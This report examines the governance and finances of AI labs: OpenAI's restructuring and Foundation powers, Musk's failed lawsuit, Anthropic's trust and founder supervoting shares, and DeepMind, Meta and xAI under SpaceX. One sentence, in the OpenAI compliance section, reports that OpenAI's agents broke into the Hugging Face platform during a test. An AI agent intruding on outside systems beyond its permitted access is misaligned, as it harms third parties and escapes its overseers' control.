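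When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, it replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares, the change that mattered most to them financially. Microsoft had reportedly had a claim to about 49 percent of OpenAI's profits under the old structure, according to The Decoder. It received about 27 percent of the shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent.

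### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had started the rival lab xAI in 2023, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. He sought up to $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. A win for Musk could have undone the ownership structure on which OpenAI had just raised $122 billion.

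The case ended on May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. The jury found that Musk had sued too late. It had only an advisory role, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at someone else's expense. Counted back from the date he sued, these limits put the cut-off dates for his three claims between August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier, and the jury agreed after deliberating for less than two hours.

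The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the verdict form covered only the time limits (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. International Business Times described his appeal as continuing in July 2026. xAI's appeal to the same court is a separate case about trade secrets. If Musk won his appeal, the most likely result would be another trial, so his lawsuit looks unlikely to change OpenAI's structure for some time.

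### How much does the Foundation own?

The Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It also had rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion. These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, up from about $14 million at the start of 2025.

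The Foundation's percentage stake has fallen since, because OpenAI has sold new shares. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in committed money for its March 2026 round, at a valuation of $852 billion, but part of it was conditional. If investors had paid the full amount at once, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26 to about 22 percent. Microsoft's stake had fallen from about 27 to 24 percent by September, and if the Foundation's fell in proportion, it was about 23 percent.

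A 23 percent stake would be worth about $197 billion at the March valuation and about $290 billion at the later one of $1.25 trillion. The later round will have reduced the Foundation's stake a little more, by about one percentage point for each $50 billion of new shares sold at that price.

The Foundation could also gain shares through a warrant, which entitles it to more if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so at a valuation of $1.25 trillion its share price is at most two and a half times what it was then. The price would have to rise at least another fourfold by 2040. OpenAI describes the reward only as "significant additional equity".

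### What can the Foundation do?

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, and this control doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the Foundation's main powers. The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or, generally, create other shares that can vote on directors.

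The Foundation can also remove directors, but others apparently can too. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation had the sole power to appoint and remove them. But the California agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointments, and the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, calls the power to remove directors "non-exclusive". Other shareholders may therefore be able to force out a director the Foundation wants to keep, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

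On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, without the usual balancing against shareholders' interests. For example, if delaying a model by a month for safety reasons would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, the directors cannot count the shareholders' loss as a reason to release it. The rule still leaves some room for financial pressure, because the directors could argue that OpenAI needs the money to carry out its mission, or that a less careful rival would take its customers.

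The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). He also said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's control has practical effects. However, Kolter didn't say how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and a committee is most likely to meet resistance when a delay is expensive.

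### What can the attorneys general enforce?

If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the state's attorney general can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. The attorney general is also entitled to regular meetings with the Foundation and the company, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission.

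The strongest protection applies when the Foundation considers giving up control. Its board can surrender the Class N shares but must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in the rights of those shares. During that time, the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The agreement doesn't include a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court and rely on charity law.

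Day-to-day decisions are harder to police because a court would struggle to establish whether a director who voted to release a model was thinking about safety or revenue, whereas it can easily check whether OpenAI gave notice of a sale. Under these agreements, the attorneys general also can't order OpenAI to hold back a model, since that power belongs to the Foundation's committee.

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain coalition assessed OpenAI against each of the agreement's conditions. It found no proven breach but called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three of them: putting safety first, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. Its main example on safety was the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Nothing public shows whether the safety committee knew about the warning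 signs beforehand. The coalition is sceptical of OpenAI, but most of its complaints concern information that OpenAI could easily publish.

### Would an IPO change who is in control?

Selling shares to the public would, like the 2026 funding rounds, reduce the Foundation's ownership percentage but not its right to appoint directors, as long as it keeps its Class N shares. As of September, OpenAI hadn't amended its corporate charter since the restructuring. A new class of shares that could vote on directors would generally need the Foundation's written approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract with the company will remain in force after a listing.

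A stock market listing would make it much easier for OpenAI's shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against financial interests. They need 2 percent of the shares in an unlisted company, which would cost $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, but only $2 million worth in a listed one. Supporters of the mission could use this right, but so could investors who think OpenAI gives up too much profit. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions should help the directors defend themselves in lawsuits over those decisions.

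OpenAI has already changed its boards with an IPO in mind. In July 2026 it added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Vince will chair the audit committee (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*). Their experience should reassure investors, but both men joined the Foundation's board as well as the company's, and their banks are prominent OpenAI customers.

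### Did the nonprofit give up too much?

Critics say the nonprofit gave up an enormous amount of money in the restructuring. Under the old structure, it would have received all profits above the investors' caps. The table compares what the nonprofit would get under each structure if those caps totaled $1 trillion, an illustrative figure because the actual total isn't public. It leaves out the warrant, any later dilution and any profits the nonprofit would have received before investors reached their caps.

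| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit is better off with the stock only if profits stay below about $1.35 trillion. The critics' argument is therefore strongest in the future OpenAI was founded to prepare for, in which AI takes over much of the economy and makes its owners immensely rich.

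OpenAI replies that the change lets it raise the money it needs. Before the deal, OpenAI said the Foundation's resources would grow with the company, and if investors had refused to fund a capped structure, there might have been no large profits to share. The conditions investors attached to their money in 2024 and 2025 support this argument. But investors had also funded OpenAI for years with the caps in place, so they might have accepted higher caps instead of requiring their removal. Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the transaction, and then chose not to object.

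The Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year, around half a percent of what its stake was then worth. Nearly all its assets are OpenAI shares, so it has a financial interest in the company's success. If its safety committee stopped an important model and the share price fell by a tenth, the Foundation could lose more than $20 billion. The committee members would know about that risk, though they may not take it into account.

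The other main criticism is that almost the same people sit on both boards. When Not For Private Gain checked in September, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who wasn't also a director of the company. If the company's directors made a bad decision, nearly the same group would decide whether to remove them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified about the delayed models, which is evidence against the strongest version of Weissman's claim.

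OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that its structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". One advantage of shared directors is that they know the business well and its managers can't easily withhold information from them, a problem the old board complained of in 2023. But the arrangement works only if the directors are willing to act against a company they also help to run.

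To reduce the overlap, the attorneys general required that by late October 2026 at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021. He also joined the safety committee, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). If Christiano has stayed off the company's board, his appointment meets the requirement. He wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he is unlikely to approve releases as a formality.

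Even with Christiano, the committee is made up of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can stop the company's releases, and it suggests that the Foundation leaves most safety work to the business it is supposed to supervise.

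The Foundation could still remove Altman by appointing company directors who would dismiss him. It would be stronger than the old board in one respect. On the estimates given earlier, OpenAI's cash would last one to three years, so funders couldn't force a decision in a weekend. Employees still could, and they have more rival labs to move to than they did in 2023.

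## Who controls Anthropic?

Two small groups share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The investors who bought shares in the November 2026 listing hold only part of the remaining 49.9 percent, so they can't outvote the founders.

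The trust has existed since 2023, but the founders' majority is new. In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so one vote per share would have given him little say.

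Anthropic now has five classes of shares. Only Class A shares carry both a regular vote and a financial stake.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders set up | General matters and the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
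| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | The same matters as Class F, with one vote per share and 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes the four-to-three division of the board in the draft prospectus, and Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports the same division in the final one. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, hold two of the three seats filled by the general vote.

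The founders also have a lot of money at stake through their Class A shares. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, or roughly 13 percent of the company, based on figures in Financial Express that include some options and other rights to shares. Business Today reported that each founder's holding was worth more than $18 billion after the sale of some shares in the IPO. The founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to charity.

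### How few founders can direct the Class F share?

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to use the Class F share. Any four members can therefore control 50.1 percent of Anthropic's general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Four founders together own only about 7 percent of the company. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

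According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, which described the final prospectus, if the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, as long as enough Class A holders take part. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three, while Class A holders vote 70 to 30 for a proposal, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. Public investors can therefore decide a vote when the founders are deadlocked. Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, which makes deadlock more likely.

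As founders leave, fewer people are needed for a majority. Three are enough when Founder LLC has five members, and two when it has three. Two people could then direct half the general vote of a company that investors valued at more than $1 trillion when it listed.

### A proposal that every public investor supports

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish its reasons whenever it delays a model, and every public investor votes in favour. If the Class A shares carry 9 billion votes, a rough estimate of the current number, the Class F share carries about 9.04 billion. When the founders cast the Class F votes against the proposal, it fails with at most 49.9 percent support. If they also vote their own Class A shares against it, it loses by about 59 percent to 41.

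Selling more shares wouldn't reduce the founders' voting power, because the number of Class F votes adjusts to stay at 50.1 percent of the total. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes.

The same rule protects Anthropic from a hostile takeover after a market shock, when its shares would be cheap. A rival could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9 percent of the votes. A friendly merger would normally need the approval of both the board and a majority of the votes, so either the directors whom the trust elected or the founders could block it.

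### Removing the chief executive

Public investors can't dismiss Dario Amodei, but Anthropic's board can, and the trust now elects a majority of its directors. The trust has no direct power to dismiss him, as NDTV Profit noted. In 2023, when the trust elected only one of five directors, an Anthropic spokesperson said it "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

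If the trustees wanted to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, they would first have to persuade the four directors they had elected. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect four others, who could then outvote the remaining three, assuming the board decides such matters by simple majority. Amodei could lose his job and stay on the board, because the founders control the general vote that fills his seat.

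Zinner notes, in a newsletter that a bot helped write, that one of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval, which could make removing Amodei much harder. If someone outside the trust could withhold that approval, the trust could count on only three directors. With the fourth seat empty, the board might split three to three, and Amodei would keep his job.

The founders choose too few directors to block a dismissal in a board vote. But they could threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, as Sam Altman's supporters did at OpenAI in 2023. They might also be able to change the trust.

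### Changing the trust itself

Anthropic's charter from before the listing already let shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent if enough shareholders agreed. Anthropic called these rules "failsafe" provisions, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, whose author obtained the charter from the state of Delaware.

Until November 2025, the threshold was 75 percent of certain shareholders' votes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). An automated check on that site found that this was one of two routes. The other required majorities of the founders' shares and of the preferred shares held by Anthropic's private investors. An earlier report gave a threshold of 85 percent, perhaps because the threshold rose after November 2025.

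These figures may not reflect the rules since the listing, because Anthropic adopted a new charter with new share classes, and a route that depended on private investors' preferred shares would make little sense in a listed company. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, but doesn't give the percentages.

If the new charter had kept an 85 percent threshold and applied it to the general vote, the trust would be very hard to abolish. In addition to their own 50.1 percent, the founders would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes, which belong to ordinary shareholders. Public investors could never reach 85 percent without the founders.

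Mowshowitz reads the prospectus differently, concluding that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust, which would leave public investors with no say in that decision. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Class E shares let employees vote on specified protections, which fits his reading. The trust's powers would be an obvious thing to protect in this way.

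If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's independence depends heavily on what employees would do in a dispute. Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and many of them had shares to sell. Many of Anthropic's employees also have much of their wealth in the company, so they could lose a lot of money in a fight that damaged it. But some of them probably joined because Anthropic promised to be careful, and they might refuse to help remove the trust, which is meant to enforce that promise. They would be more likely to refuse if the trustees explained their reasons, which OpenAI's board failed to do.

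### Who are the trustees?

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Each term lasts one year, and a trustee can serve any number of terms. The trustees have to notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment, but Zinner does not mention the committee having a veto.

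Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, KSL reported, so she can learn in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates. The trust's power to elect most of the board exempts Anthropic from this rule by making it a "controlled company", so the trust has made it easier for a senior manager to help choose directors. Anthropic's audit and pay committees still have only independent directors, according to Financial Express.

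The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and they don't approve individual decisions about what Claude may do. They influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. That would presumably cover a merger, but not necessarily the release of a risky model. The trustees probably learn details about the models largely from the directors and managers whose work they are supposed to judge.

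The trustees' clearest known influence is on who sits on the board. In April 2026, for example, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He now serves on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. The trustees are not publicly known to have stopped or changed a decision that management wanted.

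### What happens when the founders leave?

Co-founders lose their membership of Founder LLC if they leave Anthropic, die or sell too many shares. They can also be removed for "cause", which in company agreements usually means serious misconduct. The rule on selling shares ensures that the people who direct the Class F votes still own a meaningful stake in Anthropic.

If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible members for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, such as the closure of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement. According to The Straits Times, successors can be eligible members as well as the original founders, so the share could outlast the founders' careers.

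After that, Class A shareholders would decide general matters and elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. KSL reported that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so shareholders would have to elect directors in stages. Companies once commonly used such a "staggered" board to slow hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect all their directors every year.

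Suppose the seven directors were split into groups of two, two and three, each including one of the three directors whom Class A shareholders elect. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares could replace those three directors, one a year for three years, but the trust would still have elected the other four. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

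The prospectus also covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission gets hold of the trust's Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. A court could enforce those provisions, but it would probably give the directors a lot of discretion in balancing safety and profit.

### Does the trust have real power?

AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors the labs' safety practices, had suggested that the trust might be powerless because shareholders could override it. After reading the old charter, the site's author said the concerns "all still stand in some form", but he found nothing worse than he expected, which he counted as a small point in Anthropic's favour.

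On paper, the trust has become stronger against outside investors who want more profit. It now elects a majority of the board, which it did not in 2023, and new public investors can't easily remove it, so it looks well protected from them. But it has perhaps become weaker against the founders, who now hold a majority of the general vote for as long as the Class F share lasts. The trust has much less protection against them if they need only the employees' support to overrule it.

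Critics can also point out that nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trustees resist management. OpenAI's safety committee has a better public record, but its requests to delay models became known only because its chair testified at the Musk trial. Anthropic's trustees may have influenced decisions privately. Directors may also avoid proposals they expect the trustees to dislike, which outsiders could not see.

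Another complaint is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. The prospectus lists it among the areas trustees should have expertise in, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise, yet Shah, Bernanke and Fontaine are known for their work in other fields. Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, was an early trustee but has since left.

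Trustees can choose good directors without knowing how to train a model. Bernanke, for example, has made unpopular decisions under pressure from markets and politicians, and that experience may be more useful in a crisis than technical knowledge. The lack of specialists matters more when management says a new model is safe and the trustees have to decide whether to believe it. At least one trustee or director should be able to challenge the technical evidence without help from the company.

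Public investors also have few ways to discipline the founders. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder to remove directors and that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The Straits Times gives Meta as an example of the danger. Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

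Unhappy investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and might lead some employees to leave. Investors with at least $2 million worth of shares (about 24,000 shares at the IPO price) can also sue the directors for failing to balance profit and public benefit. Neither selling nor suing lets investors choose who runs the company.

Anthropic says in the prospectus that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns that its leaders may make decisions that hurt the share price, even in the long term. As examples of putting safety and research first, it cites its limited release of the Mythos Preview model and its choice not to build image or video generators. These examples support the claim that the founders will give up some revenue, but they provide little evidence about the trust, since management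 could have made the same choices without it.

The best reason to give founders this much power is that investors might otherwise force them to release a dangerous model too soon. This depends on the founders' judgement staying good for many years and at much higher stakes. If it doesn't, the trust is the main remaining check, so the case for founder control is stronger if the founders can't easily overrule the trustees.

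Legal experts have worried about trustees with too much power as well as too little. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board after the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. The board's political stance later led to a dispute in which seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do what they liked to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed". Like that board, Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. An override makes the trust less independent, but it addresses Fried's concern by giving the company a way to deal with reckless trustees.

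Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said the company wanted stability. Anthropic chose a conventional board with duties to shareholders and put the trust outside it, whereas OpenAI had put a nonprofit board directly in charge. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. But Hadfield told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

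Hadfield's view is more persuasive now that the trust elects most of the board. Four directors could still dismiss a popular chief executive, and the staff could still revolt. But Anthropic's structure makes a sudden dismissal less likely, because the trustees have to work through directors who must also consider shareholders' interests. It might also make a revolt more effective, since OpenAI's staff had no formal votes against their board.

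A shortage of money could also put pressure on the trust. OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2024, yet they pushed it to restructure by attaching conditions to their funding. If Anthropic badly needed cash, a large funder could demand a weaker trust in return. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees could agree to that without the trustees' consent. Both groups would have a reason to agree, because the new money might protect the value of their shares. Anthropic has too much cash for such a demand to succeed soon, but the trust would be easiest to weaken during a crisis, when its independence would matter most.

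## Is a lab with a parent company or a single controlling owner less exposed?

A rich parent company protects a lab if all its outside funders refuse to pay at the same time, but the parent can also cut the lab's budget or rent its computers to a competitor without asking anyone outside the company. Some parents also depend on investors. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's lab xAI in February 2026, will probably have to raise new money sooner than Anthropic.

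### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays for the lab out of profits that come mostly from advertising. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, not much less than the $122 billion OpenAI announced in its March 2026 funding round, and Alphabet didn't have to give up any shares to get the money.

A parent company can forgive a debt that a bank would want repaid. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that the lab lost almost £500 million that year and that Google wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent to DeepMind.

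Google has also used its power over DeepMind. The lab's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI group, Google Brain. Alphabet's outside shareholders did not vote on either decision. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they can outvote all other shareholders.

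A long fall in advertising income is the most likely reason Alphabet would spend less on DeepMind. But Google has built the lab's Gemini models into its search engine and cloud services, so closing DeepMind would damage the business that pays for it. Alphabet would be more likely to narrow the lab's research than to close it.

Meta pays for its AI work with advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Its capital spending, mainly on data centres and chips, was $72 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. They can sell their shares, though, and he has responded to a sell-off at least once. On October 27, 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter after it forecast higher spending, much of it on virtual reality and AI. Two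 weeks later Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts, 13 percent of the staff, and lowered the spending forecast.

On October 30, 2025, Meta's shares fell 11 percent after the company announced that its spending would grow even faster in 2026. This time Zuckerberg kept spending, and Meta sold $30 billion of bonds. He probably did so because Meta's revenue was growing quickly, whereas in 2022 it was shrinking. If so, a falling share price alone is little threat to Meta's AI group, but it becomes a much greater one during an advertising slump.

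### Why did xAI merge into SpaceX?

Musk started xAI in 2023 and financed it much as OpenAI and Anthropic finance themselves, by selling shares and borrowing. In March 2025, xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in a $33 billion share deal. X brought large debts with it, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter had left it owing about $12.5 billion, and for years the banks couldn't find investors to take over the loans.

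Three months after buying X, xAI borrowed another $5 billion, part of it at a fixed rate of about 12 percent. A year later, even the lenders in Anthropic's chip deal who had no guarantee accepted 8.5 percent, so investors clearly thought xAI was a risky borrower.

SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its AI segment, which had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Much of the loss was depreciation, share-based pay and other non-cash items. Without them the loss was $1.2 billion, but the segment also spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other equipment. It therefore needed about $14 billion from outside the segment before paying any interest, more than four times its revenue.

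Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that much of xAI's small revenue came from Musk's other companies, and that pressure from regulators was growing after xAI's chatbot, Grok, spread sexualised images. SpaceX had a profitable satellite-internet service, Starlink, and lenders trusted SpaceX far more than xAI.

Musk gave a different reason for the merger, saying he wants to put data centres in orbit, which would require SpaceX's rockets. He may well believe in the plan, but it doesn't explain the hurry. Starship, the rocket that would launch these data centres, had still not entered commercial service in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Meanwhile, xAI had to pay its lenders interest every year.

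### What became of the debts?

In March 2026, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan and used it to repay $17.5 billion that X and xAI owed. The loan's interest rate was 4.58 percent at the end of that month. The Next Web estimated that the refinancing cut the yearly interest bill roughly in half, to about $900 million.

The bridge loan was due in September 2027, though SpaceX could extend it by six months. In June, SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds and planned to repay the whole loan with the proceeds, according to SpaceX's *Investor Updates* (2026). The bonds pay 5.35 to 6.65 percent, about 5.9 percent on average. At that rate, $20 billion of debt costs almost $1.2 billion a year, so SpaceX has given up about a third of the saving. In return, none of the bonds falls due before 2031.

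The merger made the debt cheaper because SpaceX owes the new bonds itself and must repay them even if Grok fails. The old lenders had to rely on X and xAI for repayment. SpaceX's shareholders have therefore taken on a risk that xAI's lenders wanted about 12 percent a year to bear.

### What do SpaceX's shareholders now pay for?

The merger valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX's existing shareholders therefore gave up a fifth of the combined company for a business that was losing money. The table shows what they have paid for since. The 2025 figures treat the companies as if they had already merged.

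| SpaceX, $ billions | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| AI operating result | −6.4 | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| Capital spending on AI | 12.7 | 7.7 | 16.4 |
| Capital spending, whole company | 20.7 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

SpaceX made an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025, but would have made an operating profit of $3.8 billion without its AI segment. In the first quarter of 2026, the whole company's operations brought in $1 billion of cash, and it spent more than seven times that on AI equipment alone.

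SpaceX went public on June 12, 2026, raising $75 billion at $135 a share, and planned to spend part of the money on AI computing. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the research firm Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half of what buyers were paying. Funds that track the MSCI share indexes had to buy shares within ten trading days regardless of price, so many ordinary savers now own a little of xAI through SpaceX.

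SpaceX has also paid for AI with new shares. Its prospectus described an option to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. At the IPO price, the purchase would have required about 444 million shares, worth $60 billion. SpaceX has since completed the purchase.

SpaceX's AI segment made $431 million in the third quarter, its first quarterly profit since the merger, according to onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026). Sriram (2026) reported in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* that most of the segment's revenue came from renting computers to other AI developers, including Anthropic and Google, so Grok was not the main reason for the profit.

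Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centre in Tennessee, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. If it paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, it supplied about half of the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. The contract runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Next Wave Wire's *SpaceX IPO Filing Drops* (2026), citing Reuters.

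This deal is the clearest example of an owner redirecting a lab's resources. xAI built Colossus to train Grok, and Musk now rents capacity there to Anthropic, one of Grok's strongest competitors, for $15 billion a year. The deal makes sense for SpaceX's shareholders because Anthropic pays more for the computers than Grok has earned with them. But SpaceX, xAI's parent, now relies on a stand-alone lab for much of its income. If a market shock forced Anthropic to cut its spending, SpaceX could lose that income within three months.

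SpaceX is also spending its cash quickly. In the third quarter it spent $10 billion more than it took in, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). It ended September with $51 billion more cash than debt, and it expected capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. The broker calculated that SpaceX would need to raise more cash within six months, whereas Anthropic has enough for several years.

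SpaceX builds its own data centres and could build fewer of them, an option Anthropic mostly lacks because it is bound by its compute contracts. According to SpaceX's prospectus, if the company needs less data-centre capacity than expected, it may cut AI spending and use the money elsewhere in the company. This would help SpaceX survive a shock but would hurt its AI business.

### What did the merger do to control?

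Musk already controlled both companies, so the merger gave nobody new power over xAI. It mainly spread the cost of his decisions across more people.

Musk held about 82.4 percent of SpaceX's votes after the listing, based on the company's final plans for the offering. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, and those shares also elect a majority of the directors. About a fifth of all the votes come from shares he hasn't earned yet. He keeps most of these only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and founds a colony of a million people on Mars, but he can already vote with them. Without them he would still have about 78 percent of the votes.

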